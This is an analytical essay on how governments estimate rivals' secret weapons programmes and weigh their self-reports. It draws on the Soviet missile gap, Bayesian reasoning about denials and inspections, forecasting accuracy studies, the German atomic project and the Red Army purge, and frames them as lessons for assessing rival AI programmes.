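# How far a rival's self-reports and outside estimates of its secret AI programmes can be trusted

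## How outsiders estimate what a rival can do, and what a statement is worth

Governments want to know what weapons their rivals have and what they are building. Rivals seldom tell them, so outsiders work from fragments such as a defector's story, a satellite photograph, a purchase order or a speech. They use these to make a capability estimate, which is a judgement of what a rival can do now or by a given date, including how uncertain that judgement is. A self-report is anything a state, army or company says about its own programme, whether a boast, denial, assurance or published figure. Outsiders get estimates wrong because they lack the facts, whereas a rival has the facts but may misreport them to keep others from knowing.

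For most of the twentieth century, governments tried to assess rivals' secret work on aircraft, missiles, and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they now do the same for artificial intelligence. American and Chinese officials each want to know how good the other side's AI systems are, how much computing hardware supports them and how the other side's army uses them, and much of that work is secret. Nobody can yet check most estimates of secret AI work against the truth, but historians can check estimates of several older programmes because archives opened, witnesses talked or inspectors went in.

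### Four questions and five kinds of source

An estimate can be about technical capability, quantity, readiness or intention, and many disputes over estimates come from confusing them. For an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, technical capability is whether a country can build one that flies. Quantity is how many it has. Readiness is whether crews could fire them today, with fuel in the tanks and some confidence of hitting the target. Intention is what the country's leaders plan to build and what they mean to do with it. The answers can differ widely. In 1961, for example, the Soviet Union had an excellent rocket but almost no ICBM force.

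No single kind of source covers all four. Human agents and defectors can report what leaders plan and what officers think of their own equipment, which no camera can record, but they are few, their knowledge goes out of date, and the rival may have planted them. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA overview by Bird and Bird, reports that émigrés supplied most of the early American information on Soviet missiles, but that they knew a fair amount about past development and little about current activity. Intercepted signals include radio messages, radar tracks and telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its makers during a test. Telemetry is very good evidence of performance, but only for missiles that are launched.

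Imagery from aircraft and satellites lets analysts count large objects in the open if the camera passed over the right place. Open publications, from newspapers to technical journals, are plentiful and easy to collect, though the rival's censors have reviewed them first. Trade records help because even a secret programme has to buy things, but a purchase often has an innocent use as well. A CIA analysis of June 1961 had separate headings for test-range activity, production, deployment and "Soviet programming decisions", and put Soviet public statements under the last, as evidence about decisions.

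### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test, and within weeks Soviet rockets put the first two artificial satellites into orbit. The technical capability was real, but over the next four years many Americans came to hold the false belief, known as the missile gap, that the Soviet Union was acquiring ICBMs earlier and in greater numbers than the United States.

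Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to encourage the belief that his country's ICBM production was advancing. *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability*, published in April 1959 by the US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service, listed all his public statements on the subject. In November 1957 he spoke of "production", and a year later he said it had been "successfully set up". In January 1959 he said the country had "organized" serial production, and in February that it had "mastered" it. The analysts checked each Russian verb in the dictionary and noticed that official Soviet translators had begun to render "serial" as "volume". The sequence suggested to them that production was moving to higher stages. They also noticed that TASS, the Soviet news agency, had changed its account of a speech by the official Dmitri Ustinov. The first summary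 said he had claimed serial production of "various types" of ICBM, but later versions removed the phrase.

This reading was careful but produced nothing useful. Whatever the factories were producing, the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers by the middle of 1960, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a secret CIA history since declassified. The history also records that in a June 1959 paper the CIA accepted as fact the claim that mass production had begun. In a January 1960 study, the CIA treated Khrushchev's speeches of the previous three years as expressing his "calculation" of the balance of forces, as though he were stating his private estimate in public.

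Better evidence was already available. In August 1959 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, convened a panel of engineers and officers under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. By the panel's previous meeting, in November 1958, American sensors had recorded ten Soviet ICBM tests, and the members expected another 20 to 30 by the following July. Only 15 more took place. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and no longer believed it was a crash effort. It still thought that the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles operational by late 1962.

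The next National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, came out in November 1959. It endorsed the panel's view that the programme was proceeding in an orderly fashion, but did not project how many missiles the Soviets would deploy. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the February 1960 estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, did so, and stated at the outset that its critical feature was a judgement about Soviet goals. Its drafters calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would need to cripple the American bomber bases (400 to 500 on launchers by mid-1961), saw no sign of the crash programme needed to build such a force, and settled on 140 to 200. Parkinson and Potter add that the low end of the range corresponded to the output of one factory and the high end to that of two. Nobody had seen an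 operational missile in the field, so the range was an inference from presumed Soviet goals and factory capacity rather than a count.

The dissenting estimate also depended on a judgement of Soviet intentions. The Air Force's intelligence chief projected 640 launchers for mid-1963, against the majority's 350 to 450, because he believed that Soviet leaders sought "decisive military superiority" and would not be content with deterrence. All parties agreed that Soviet industry could produce such a force, but they disagreed about whether Soviet leaders intended to build it. Congress found this distinction hard to follow. Defence secretary Neil McElroy had testified in 1959 that the Soviets "could have" a three-to-one lead. His successor, Thomas Gates, testified in January 1960 that there was no gap, since analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do.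 Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the standard had changed.

Meanwhile the search for launch sites kept failing. In early 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and rated four others as possible. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, so someone should have noticed signs of the work. The Air Force replied that the collectors were looking in the wrong places. Both positions fitted the facts, because the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, had photographed only part of the country. The less likely a search is to find existing sites, the weaker the evidence its failure gives that there are none. The Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, and the flights over their territory ended.

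With no new photographs, the agencies went back over the old material in what *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the estimate of August 1960, calls an "extensive re-examination". This left them disagreeing more than before. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the competing projections for mid-1963 as 200 launchers (Army and Navy), 400 (CIA) and 700 (Air Force). Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes.

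American intelligence then gained three new sources within a year. Corona, the first American photographic satellite, returned its first film in August 1960, and according to Bird and Bird, that one mission yielded more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were coarser than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In October 1960 Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam from the day after his death, followed by three months without a launch, and agents later reported an explosion there. The analysts concluded that a new type of ICBM had blown up at its first test. If a replacement was that far along, the Soviets had less reason to build the old model in quantity. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel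 in Soviet military intelligence who was passing documents to the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and the ICBM force practically non-existent. Parkinson and Potter judge that his word alone would not have settled the question, but it fitted what the other sources showed.

*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) cut the estimate sharply. The figures below compare successive estimates of operational launchers with the force that later analysis established.

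| Date of estimate | For mid-1961 | For mid-1963 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 (Air Force 185) | 350–450 (Air Force 640) | Office of the Historian |
| August 1960 | CIA 150, Army and Navy 50, Air Force 200 | CIA 400, Army and Navy 200, Air Force 700 | *Briefing Notes* |
| June 1961 | 50–100 (Army and Navy "a few", Air Force at least 120) | 150–300 (Army and Navy 100–200, Air Force 550) | Parkinson and Potter |
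| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force about 50) | 75–125 (Air Force about 250) | Office of the Historian |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 | Parkinson and Potter |

The February 1960 estimate for mid-1961 was too high by a factor of at least 35. Even in September 1961, when the drafters had satellite photographs, the low end of the agreed range was more than twice the true figure, because they allowed for sites they had not found. They had reason to do so, since two of the five complexes they now listed as confirmed or possible had never been on anyone's list of suspected sites, and many places on those lists had turned out to be empty. The forecast for mid-1963, however, was right. The "actual" figures are an American reconstruction, but Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled a similar number. In remarks published by the National Park Service, he put the Soviet force in Kennedy's time at about six missiles.

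The estimators had missed one decision by Soviet leaders, probably made in about 1958, to deploy only a handful of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and wait for its successor. The SS-6 was powerful and reliable, but its super-cooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and each site needed an enormous amount of support equipment. Analysts saw the SS-6 tests continue and assumed that deployment would follow. Parkinson and Potter call this assumption the major flaw of the February 1960 estimate, but grant that the tests were the strongest evidence anyone had.

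Self-interest on the American side pushed in the same direction. Bird and Bird observe that the largest exaggerations came from the Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile threat, and that the Army and Navy had their own budgets in mind when they gave low estimates. Yet even the low estimates of 1960 were too high, so budgets cannot be the whole explanation. The agencies also got some things right. Khrushchev had a large force of medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America, though this was not the force he was boasting about. The agencies had put it at roughly 250 to 300 launchers, and the new photographs supported that figure.

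### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

Khrushchev's claims were cheap talk, meaning statements that are as easy for the speaker to make when they are false as when they are true. Cheap talk can sometimes inform the listener, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, shows when. In the standard example of their model, the speaker knows its own strength, a number *m* that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener hears a message and picks a response *y*, which it wants to match *m*. The speaker wants the response to be *m* + *b*, where *b* measures how far it wants to be overrated.

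If *b* is zero, the speaker can tell the truth. If *b* is 0.1, exact reports are useless, because every speaker would add a little and every listener would subtract it again. The speaker can still give a coarse report, saying "weak" if *m* is below 0.3 and "strong" otherwise, and the listener responds with the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker whose strength is exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no speaker gains by switching messages. Once *b* reaches 0.25, even the coarse report is uninformative, and the listener does best to ignore the speaker. A leader who wants to look as strong as possible whatever the facts has a *b* well above 0.25.

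*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why a state might misrepresent its strength. War is costly, he argues, so two states that agreed about their relative strength and resolve could usually find a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. But each knows its own strength better than the other does, and each has an incentive to misrepresent it to get a better bargain. A weak state gains by bluffing, while a strong one may gain by hiding what it has if disclosure would let the opponent prepare a counter. Khrushchev made his missile claims while pressing the Western powers over Berlin, when Fearon's argument would give reason to expect exaggeration. A state that wants to escape attention or sanctions has reason to understate what it has. A listener therefore can't apply a standard discount to everything a rival says.

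Robert Jervis, another political scientist, drew the most useful practical distinction, between signals and indices, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals are statements or acts whose meaning rests on convention, so a deceiver can send them as easily as an honest state. Indices carry some evidence in themselves, because observers believe they are tied to the capability or intention in question. "We have mastered serial production" is a signal. The number of test flights in a year is an index, and the Hyland panel learned more from 15 launches than the broadcast monitors learned from Khrushchev's choice of verbs. Mihalka, a historian of Soviet deception, similarly concludes in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* that inferring intentions requires weighing actions and preparations as well as statements, and comparing the forces claimed with the forces deployed.

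Indices are hard to fake, but not impossible. Two years before the first ICBM test, American analysts overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* reports the later explanation that the Soviets had staged a deception at their 1955 Aviation Day display. By the usual account, the same aircraft flew past the spectators more than once, so the analysts saw real bombers but miscounted them.

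A costly signal is informative because it would hurt a deceiver much more than an honest party, as admitting inspectors would. A lavish parade does not qualify, because it costs a strong army and a weak one about the same. The act must also bear on the question in doubt. In November 1957 Khrushchev told the American correspondent Henry Shapiro that doubters should hold a "peaceful rocket contest" with him, as Time reported. The offer carried little risk for him, because he had a rocket that worked. A contest would have demonstrated technical capability, which was hardly in dispute by then, but not how many missiles he had. Inviting outsiders to count the launchers would have helped show that, but he made no such offer.

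### How far a denial should move belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this. Write the belief that a rival has a hidden programme as odds, the probability that it exists divided by the probability that it does not. New evidence multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the programme exists than if it does not:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the programme exists) / P(evidence if it does not)

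Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival has a hidden programme, which is odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The rival then denies having one. A state without a programme would certainly deny it, so the probability of a denial is 1.0. A state with a programme would almost certainly deny it too, with a probability of, say, 0.95, which leaves room for the occasional silence or confession. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95, which lowers the odds to about 0.41 and the outsider's estimate to about 29%. A second denial next month would not change the estimate further, because the same policy produces both statements.

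Suppose instead that the rival gives inspectors full access. A state with something to hide would rarely do so, say with probability 0.1. An innocent state would do so with probability, say, 0.6, since it may still refuse in order to protect ordinary military secrets. The likelihood ratio is one sixth, so the odds that the rival has something to hide fall to about 0.07, which is a probability of about 7%.

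This result depends mostly on the 0.1 probability that a guilty state grants access. If the rival can clear a site before the inspectors arrive, a guilty state risks much less by letting them in, and might do so with probability 0.4. Access then lowers the belief that the rival is guilty only to about 22%. With the original figures, a guilty state refuses nine times in ten and an innocent one four times in ten, so a refusal raises that belief from 30% to about 49%. An innocent state that refuses for reasons of its own will therefore look guiltier, and its true denials will do almost nothing to change that. Iraq was in roughly this position before 2003.

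Khrushchev's boasts of volume production were similarly weak evidence. He had every reason to make them whether or not they were true, so the likelihood ratio was close to one, and they should have barely changed the production estimate in the CIA paper of June 1959.

### How often intelligence analysts are right

Famous failures such as the missile gap are a poor sample of intelligence forecasts. Few intelligence services score their forecasts, but one Canadian unit made this possible by recording probabilities as numbers. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines reports that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote between March 2005 and December 2011 for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves the Canadian prime minister's department and other senior officials. In the internal versions, the analysts attached a number from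 0 to 10 to their unconditional forecasts. One forecast gave one chance in ten that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those had numbers. Two outside experts coded the outcomes. Removing unclear outcomes and a few other cases left 1,514 forecasts.

The analysts were on the right side of even odds in 94% of the forecasts. Mandel and Barnes also computed the Brier score, the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0. The analysts scored 0.074, while always forecasting the overall frequency of events in this sample would have scored 0.240. The analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, against about 20% for the best of the political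 experts studied earlier by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Pushing every forecast towards 0 or 1 by a fixed formula cut the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) tested whether easy questions explained the analysts' accuracy. Of the 3,622 forecasts, they could code 2,013. Accuracy was again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. The reports' headline judgements scored as well as the rest, which suggests that trivial questions had not inflated the results.

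The Canadian forecasts do not show how well analysts can judge secret programmes, because they mostly concerned public events, such as wars and elections, within about a year. A hidden weapons programme has staff whose job is to make the evidence look the same whether or not the programme exists, which pushes the likelihood ratio of what the analyst sees towards one.

The scoring also leaves out forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous. These made up about a fifth of the numbered forecasts, and counting them as partial hits and misses worsened the Brier score only slightly, to 0.090. For a secret programme, nearly all outcomes may stay ambiguous for decades. Parkinson and Potter could score the 1960 estimates only because satellites had since photographed the launch sites.

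Mistakes about a single programme are also correlated. Across 1,514 forecasts on a wide range of events, one analyst's mistake barely changes the average. But the American projections of Soviet ICBMs for 1961, 1962 and 1963 all rested on the assumption that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 widely, so they were all wrong, as were all the agencies that shared the assumption. The projections were also overconfident, whereas the Canadian forecasts were underconfident. The true number for mid-1961 was below the agreed range in the estimates of February 1960, June 1961 and September 1961. Applying the Canadian correction, which makes forecasts bolder, would have made those estimates worse.

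## Two purges with known outcomes: German physics and the Red Army

A purge is the removal of many officers, officials or scientists for political, disciplinary or racial reasons. Outsiders usually expect it to weaken the state that carries it out. Historians can test this expectation against two purges of the 1930s because archives on both later opened. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and in 1937 and 1938 Stalin's government removed some 34,000 officers from the Red Army. Both purges did real damage, but outsiders later overestimated Germany's atomic programme and underestimated the Red Army. The Allies feared a German atomic bomb that Germany was making no serious effort to build, while German and British military staffs expected the Soviet Union to lose quickly if Germany attacked.

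### The dismissals of 1933

German professors were civil servants, so the Nazi government could dismiss them under a single law, the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service of 7 April 1933. It forced out officials of "non-Aryan" descent, which in practice meant anyone with a Jewish grandparent, and those the regime considered politically unreliable. At first it exempted those who had held their posts since 1914 or had fought at the front. Roughly one in seven university physicists lost a post, and their work had attracted much more than a seventh of citations. Albert Einstein and Max Born were among the physicists who left Germany.

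In *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals and the later Allied bombing to measure how much a university department's research depends on its scientists and how much on its buildings and equipment. Good departments attract both, but he could separate their effects because the dismissals and bombing hit departments for reasons that had little to do with how their research was going. A 10% loss of scientific staff reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), and the effect persisted in the long run. Losing star scientists did particular harm. A 10% loss of buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments later recovered.

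Waldinger's earlier paper, *Peer effects in science* (2012), examined the scientists who stayed, using data on all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. It found no evidence that losing colleagues in their own department made those who stayed less productive. The two results are compatible if a department loses the work its dismissed members would have done and can't find equally good replacements, while its remaining members stay about as productive as before. A purged country can therefore suffer a large and lasting loss of research and still have excellent individual scientists. However, both papers measure academic science, and an atomic bomb also needs engineers, factories and a government willing to pay for them.

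### What the Allies believed about a German bomb

Many of the first people to fear a German bomb were émigrés. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, names Leo Szilard and Einstein in the United States and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain. They knew how much talent Germany had driven out, but also who had stayed, above all Werner Heisenberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for his part in creating quantum mechanics. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, told Makhijani that the scientists had always worried about Heisenberg and his colleagues. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* also cites Heisenberg's presence as a reason the fear lasted.

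It made sense for the Allies to give more weight to the physicists who had stayed. The number of dismissals showed how far German physics had shrunk, but the Allies needed to know whether enough good physicists remained to design one weapon, and a handful might be enough. German laboratories were still making important discoveries. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, more than five years after the civil service law.

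The estimate was weak because it rested on almost nothing else. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be "dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs would be ready. Wellerstein points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German work. Compton assumed that the Germans were as clever as the Americans and equally aware of the possibilities. He also wanted the American project to go faster, and his warning served that purpose, much as high missile estimates later served the US Air Force.

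Compton was right about what the Germans knew but wrong about what they would do with it. According to Wellerstein, German physicists had seen the same possibilities at the same time but judged the work harder and riskier. In 1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort, more than they could spare, and that anyone else was extremely unlikely to succeed. Compton and the Germans each wrongly assumed that the other side would judge the project as they did.

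Better information arrived in 1943 from British agents in Germany and the neutral countries, among them Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for the scientific publisher Springer. By the end of that year the British had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. They could follow Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would have expected if he were running a secret crash programme, and they saw no sign of the huge plants that a bomb would require.

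General Leslie Groves, who commanded the American bomb project, wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, in January 1944. Groves agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". He wanted someone to explain away German scientists' early interest in the subject and the repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material. The British evidence, like the evidence from the failed search for Soviet launch sites in 1960, was mostly an absence of signs.

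Suppose, for illustration, that Groves began with a 30% belief in a German production effort, and that British agents had a 0.2 probability of seeing nothing if the effort existed and a 0.95 probability if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.21, and seeing nothing lowers the belief to about 8%. As the American plants grew, it became clearer how large any rival project would have to be and how hard it would be to hide. That would lower the 0.2 figure and make the lack of sightings stronger evidence against a German effort. Even an 8% chance of a bomb in Hitler's hands could justify continuing at full speed. Groves's memo therefore expressed a reasonable policy more than a different estimate, though, as Wellerstein observes, the uncertainty was also convenient for him.

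His superiors changed their language during 1944. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense.

### Alsos and Farm Hall

The Alsos mission, a team of Allied scientists and intelligence officers, followed the advancing armies into Europe to find out what the Germans had done. Under its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, the team read captured documents, inspected laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In late November 1944 Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one within a reasonable time. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945, by which time Alsos had seized the remaining material and people. Alsos found a small research programme and an unfinished experimental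 reactor at Haigerloch in south-west Germany. Wellerstein cautions that it may have missed some things, because documents it did not recover have since come to light, but he does not think they overturn the main conclusion.

From July 1945 until January 1946 the British held ten of the captured scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house fitted with hidden microphones. The men's conversations there are better evidence than their answers to interrogators, but they still had reputations to protect. Another of Wellerstein's posts on Restricted Data compares versions of a story that Heisenberg told several times. Heisenberg said that about a year earlier a man from the German Foreign Office had told him of an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden and had asked whether this was possible. In the first version, Heisenberg had answered no "with complete conviction". In a later version,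 told when he was starting to believe the news from Hiroshima, he had answered yes. Wellerstein suggests that he may have been saving face. If the first version is true, Germany's leading nuclear physicist gave his own government a badly wrong estimate of its rival.

### Why the German project stayed small

The timing suggests that the purge was not the main cause of the gap between the German and American projects. Wellerstein judges that the two were still in similar positions in 1942, nine years after the civil service law. If the dismissals had crippled German nuclear physics, the gap should have opened earlier. It opened when the American government decided to build an industry and the German government did not. SleuthSayers (2018), a writers' blog, recounts Heisenberg's explanation that it would have been ludicrous to ask for a hundred thousand men for a job with no guarantee of success.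 Germany was by then fighting the Soviet Union, and Allied bombers later made large plants hard to protect.

German scientists also made errors. In 1941 Walther Bothe measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and wrongly concluded that it would not work in a reactor, apparently because his samples were impure. This left the project dependent on heavy water from Norway, where the Allies sabotaged production. On the night he heard about Hiroshima at Farm Hall, Heisenberg thought a bomb would need about a ton of the rare uranium isotope U-235, and he reached a far smaller figure only in the following days. But overestimating the explosive needed probably did not stop the Germans, since an army report of February 1942 had already put the amount at between 10 and 100 kilograms. Thomas Powers, however, argues in *Heisenberg's War* that Heisenberg understood the bomb and held back. The Farm Hall recordings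 are difficult to reconcile with this, unless he was pretending to his colleagues too.

The purge may have mattered more for what it gave Germany's enemies. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls, then in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a kilogram or so of U-235. The figure was too low, but because of it the British government took the idea seriously. Nobody can say what the dismissed physicists would have achieved in Germany. Even with them, the German project would have needed money, labour and factories that the government chose to use elsewhere, and it failed more because of that choice than because it lacked physicists.

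### How many officers the Red Army lost

The Soviet purge was bloodier and much larger. In June 1937 a secret court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the army's best-known moderniser, and seven other commanders on false charges of treason, and the secret police (the NKVD) shot them that night. Defence commissar Kliment Voroshilov called on all servicemen to report hidden enemies, and denunciations spread through the army.

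For decades historians thought the purge had claimed as many as 50,000 of about 100,000 officers. The historian Roger Reese, in an article on HistoryNet, puts the share at 12.5% at most. His chapter *The Red Army and the Great Purges* (2009) credits the revision to documents that Soviet journals published in 1989 and 1990. These showed that local party branches had expelled thousands of officers for associating with "enemies of the people" or, in 1938, with foreigners. The army then discharged these men, but many never went to prison.

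Richard Overy's *Russia's War*, as quoted in The Concord Review (2021), says that the army dismissed 34,000 officers in 1937 and 1938, that the NKVD arrested 9,500 of them, and that 11,596 were back in service by May 1940. About 22,400 had therefore not returned, or 12.5% of the 179,000 officers employed in 1938, which matches Reese's figure. Overy also writes that only 3.7% of the 1938 officer corps were still discharged in 1940. That would be about 6,600 men, so the percentage probably counts only those dismissed in 1938.

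The older figure came partly from the army itself. Reese reports that the armed forces exaggerated their losses during the purge, perhaps to persuade Stalin to stop it. After his death, the army had another reason to make the damage look large, because it could blame him for the defeats of 1941. The army thus had something to gain by overstating a weakness that an outsider might expect a state to hide.

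The average also doesn't show that the purge fell most heavily on senior officers. It removed about an eighth of the officer corps, but Sonin (2025) finds that in less than two years the regime repressed more than half of the 1,844 officers who held general-grade ranks at the end of 1936. The army discharged 1,336 commanders ranked colonel or higher in 1937 and 1938, including 52 corps commanders and 123 division commanders.

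### What foreign staffs concluded

The executions were public knowledge. In a despatch of early 1938, *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Henderson) to the Secretary of State*, Loy Henderson, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, reported the opinions of other countries' military attachés. All the attachés agreed that the purge had harmed the army, as had the return in May 1937 of political commissars, who shared control of each unit with its commander. They disagreed only about how much harm had been done and how to repair it. Henderson thought their agreement worth reporting because their countries had very different interests. But the attachés discussed the subject with one another and saw much the same evidence, so their views were not independent.

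Most of the attachés sensibly forecast that the army could recover within two or three years if Stalin again trusted his commanders and let them reorganise it without political interference. Stalin restored single command only in August 1940, so their forecast implied recovery in about 1942 or 1943. Later estimates often left out the attachés' expectation that the damage would be temporary.

British readers argued about the same few facts. A correspondent in The Spectator's *The Red Army* (1938) claimed that the executions might have strengthened the army by removing traitors. A month later, another in the magazine's *The Soviet Army* (1938) complained that the public was "reduced to guessing" without a competent and impartial eyewitness. Basseches (1939), who had reported from Russia for a Viennese newspaper for fifteen years, recalled that news of the purge had made the Red Army look like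 "a giant with feet of clay".

Many officers had a low opinion of the army in any case. *Col. Philip R. Faymonville and the Red Army, 1934–43* describes a disagreement between two American officers, Faymonville and Nimmer. Faymonville was well disposed to the Soviet Union, while Nimmer thought it could not win a war against a comparable first-class power. Nimmer may have formed this view before the purge. Searle's *Uneasy Intelligence Collaboration, Genuine Ill Will, with an Admixture of Ideology* quotes a British intelligence summary of November 1939, which reported a consensus that the army's value for war "remains low". Searle finds it hard to separate such professional judgements from British officers' dislike of communism.

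The Soviet Union started the Winter War by attacking Finland on 30 November 1939, and for two months a much smaller Finnish army inflicted terrible losses on it. These losses seemed to prove the pessimists right, but they were weaker evidence of the purge's effects than they seemed. The army was expanding rapidly, and nearly half of the 158,000 officers commissioned in 1938 and 1939 had trained for six months or less, so it would probably have fought badly without a purge. The Soviets also regrouped, broke through the Finnish defences in February 1940 and won the war in March. Megargee writes in *Rejecting Catastrophe*, his study of the German high command, that German generals noticed the early failures but disregarded how quickly Soviet officers had learned from them. The Soviet victory over a Japanese force at Khalkhin Gol in August 1939 also did little to change foreign opinion.

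### Two hundred divisions expected, 360 counted

When Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, its generals expected to win in 11 to 14 weeks. British planners had made a similar forecast three days earlier. On the eve of the attack, Winston Churchill told his dinner guests that Russia "will assuredly be defeated", according to his secretary's diary (cited in Lytton 2012). On 3 July Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff, wrote in his diary that the campaign had probably been won within 14 days. On 11 August he wrote that the Germans had underestimated "the Russian colossus". They had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

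Megargee warns that Halder edited his diary heavily after the war. Megargee's own figures show two separate German mistakes. By 1 August the Soviets had 401 divisions. They had lost 46 since the invasion and formed 144 new ones, so they must have started with about 303. The Germans had therefore missed about a third of these, and had also failed to foresee how many more the Soviet state could create in six weeks. The Germans believed the Red Army had 2 million men, when it had more than 5 million, and by 1 July the Soviets had called up another 5.3 million.

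The Germans also made the opposite mistake, overestimating the number of units in the western border districts by 30 to 50%. They planned to destroy the Soviet armies west of the Dvina and Dnieper rivers, and believed there would then be no strategic reserve to replace them. Because their estimates put too many Soviet divisions near the border and too few overall, the plan looked much better than it was.

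The purge was one of several reasons for the German generals' confidence. They knew that Stalin had removed many senior officers, and thought that most of those left were political appointees who could not fight a modern mobile war. They had also just beaten France in a few weeks, and they regarded the Soviet population as racially inferior and its government as ready to fall. Kahn, a historian of foreign assessments of the Soviet Union, calls this expectation of collapse the greatest underestimate of all. He finds that outsiders saw the purges as a sign of weakness whatever their actual effect on Soviet strength. Evidence about the quality of commanders had little bearing on how many divisions the Soviet Union had or whether the state would survive a defeat, but it made a small army and a collapse seem more plausible.

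### How far the purge caused the defeats of 1941

The German attack destroyed much of the Soviet air force in a week, and by the autumn the Red Army had lost millions of men. Quarterly Review's *Whitewashing the Great Terror* defends the traditional explanation that the purge and its after-effects had ruined the army's leadership. The historian Robert Conquest had argued in the 1960s that the terror was important, and Soviet writers after Stalin's death also claimed that he had killed the best commanders.

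Reese doubts this. He asks why anyone would aim a purge at his best officers, and points out that Georgy Zhukov, Ivan Konev, Aleksandr Vasilevskii and other successful wartime commanders survived it. Few senior officers had much formal military education even before 1937. Above all, the army grew from 1.3 million men in 1937 to 4.5 million in 1941, and the supply of officers could not keep up.

| Date | Shortage of officers |
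|---|---|
| Before May 1937 | about 10,000 |
| January 1938 | 39,100 |
| End of 1938 | 73,000 |
| March 1940 | 125,000 |
| June 1941 | 67,000 |

Even if all the roughly 22,400 officers who had not returned by May 1940 had been serving in June 1941, the army would still have been about 45,000 officers short. Half of its existing officers had served for two years or less, and lieutenants as young as 19 commanded some companies and even battalions.

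A newer study of Soviet generals, by Sonin and others, answers Reese's question about motive. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, it found that Stalin had largely targeted promising younger men rather than just established figures. A dictator who fears a coup has a reason to do this, because an able general is more dangerous to him than a mediocre one. The total shortage of officers also understates the harm, since an army can train a lieutenant in months but needs many years to produce a corps commander. Survivors who had seen colleagues shot as traitors also had good reason not to act on their own initiative.

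The study shows whom Stalin removed, but not why his armies lost in 1941. Germany defeated France in six weeks, although France had not purged its officers. Surprise, German experience and the Red Army's half-finished expansion would probably have caused heavy Soviet defeats even without the purge. Reese himself accepts that the purge made the existing problems worse, so the dispute is about how much it contributed. The loss of senior officers was severe enough to have made the defeats larger, but the evidence does not support treating the purge as the main cause.

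### Three effects of a purge

A purge can change what a rival is able to do, how truthfully its people report to their superiors, and how much outsiders can find out. Analysts need to estimate each effect separately, both for the Red Army of 1938 and for China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) today.

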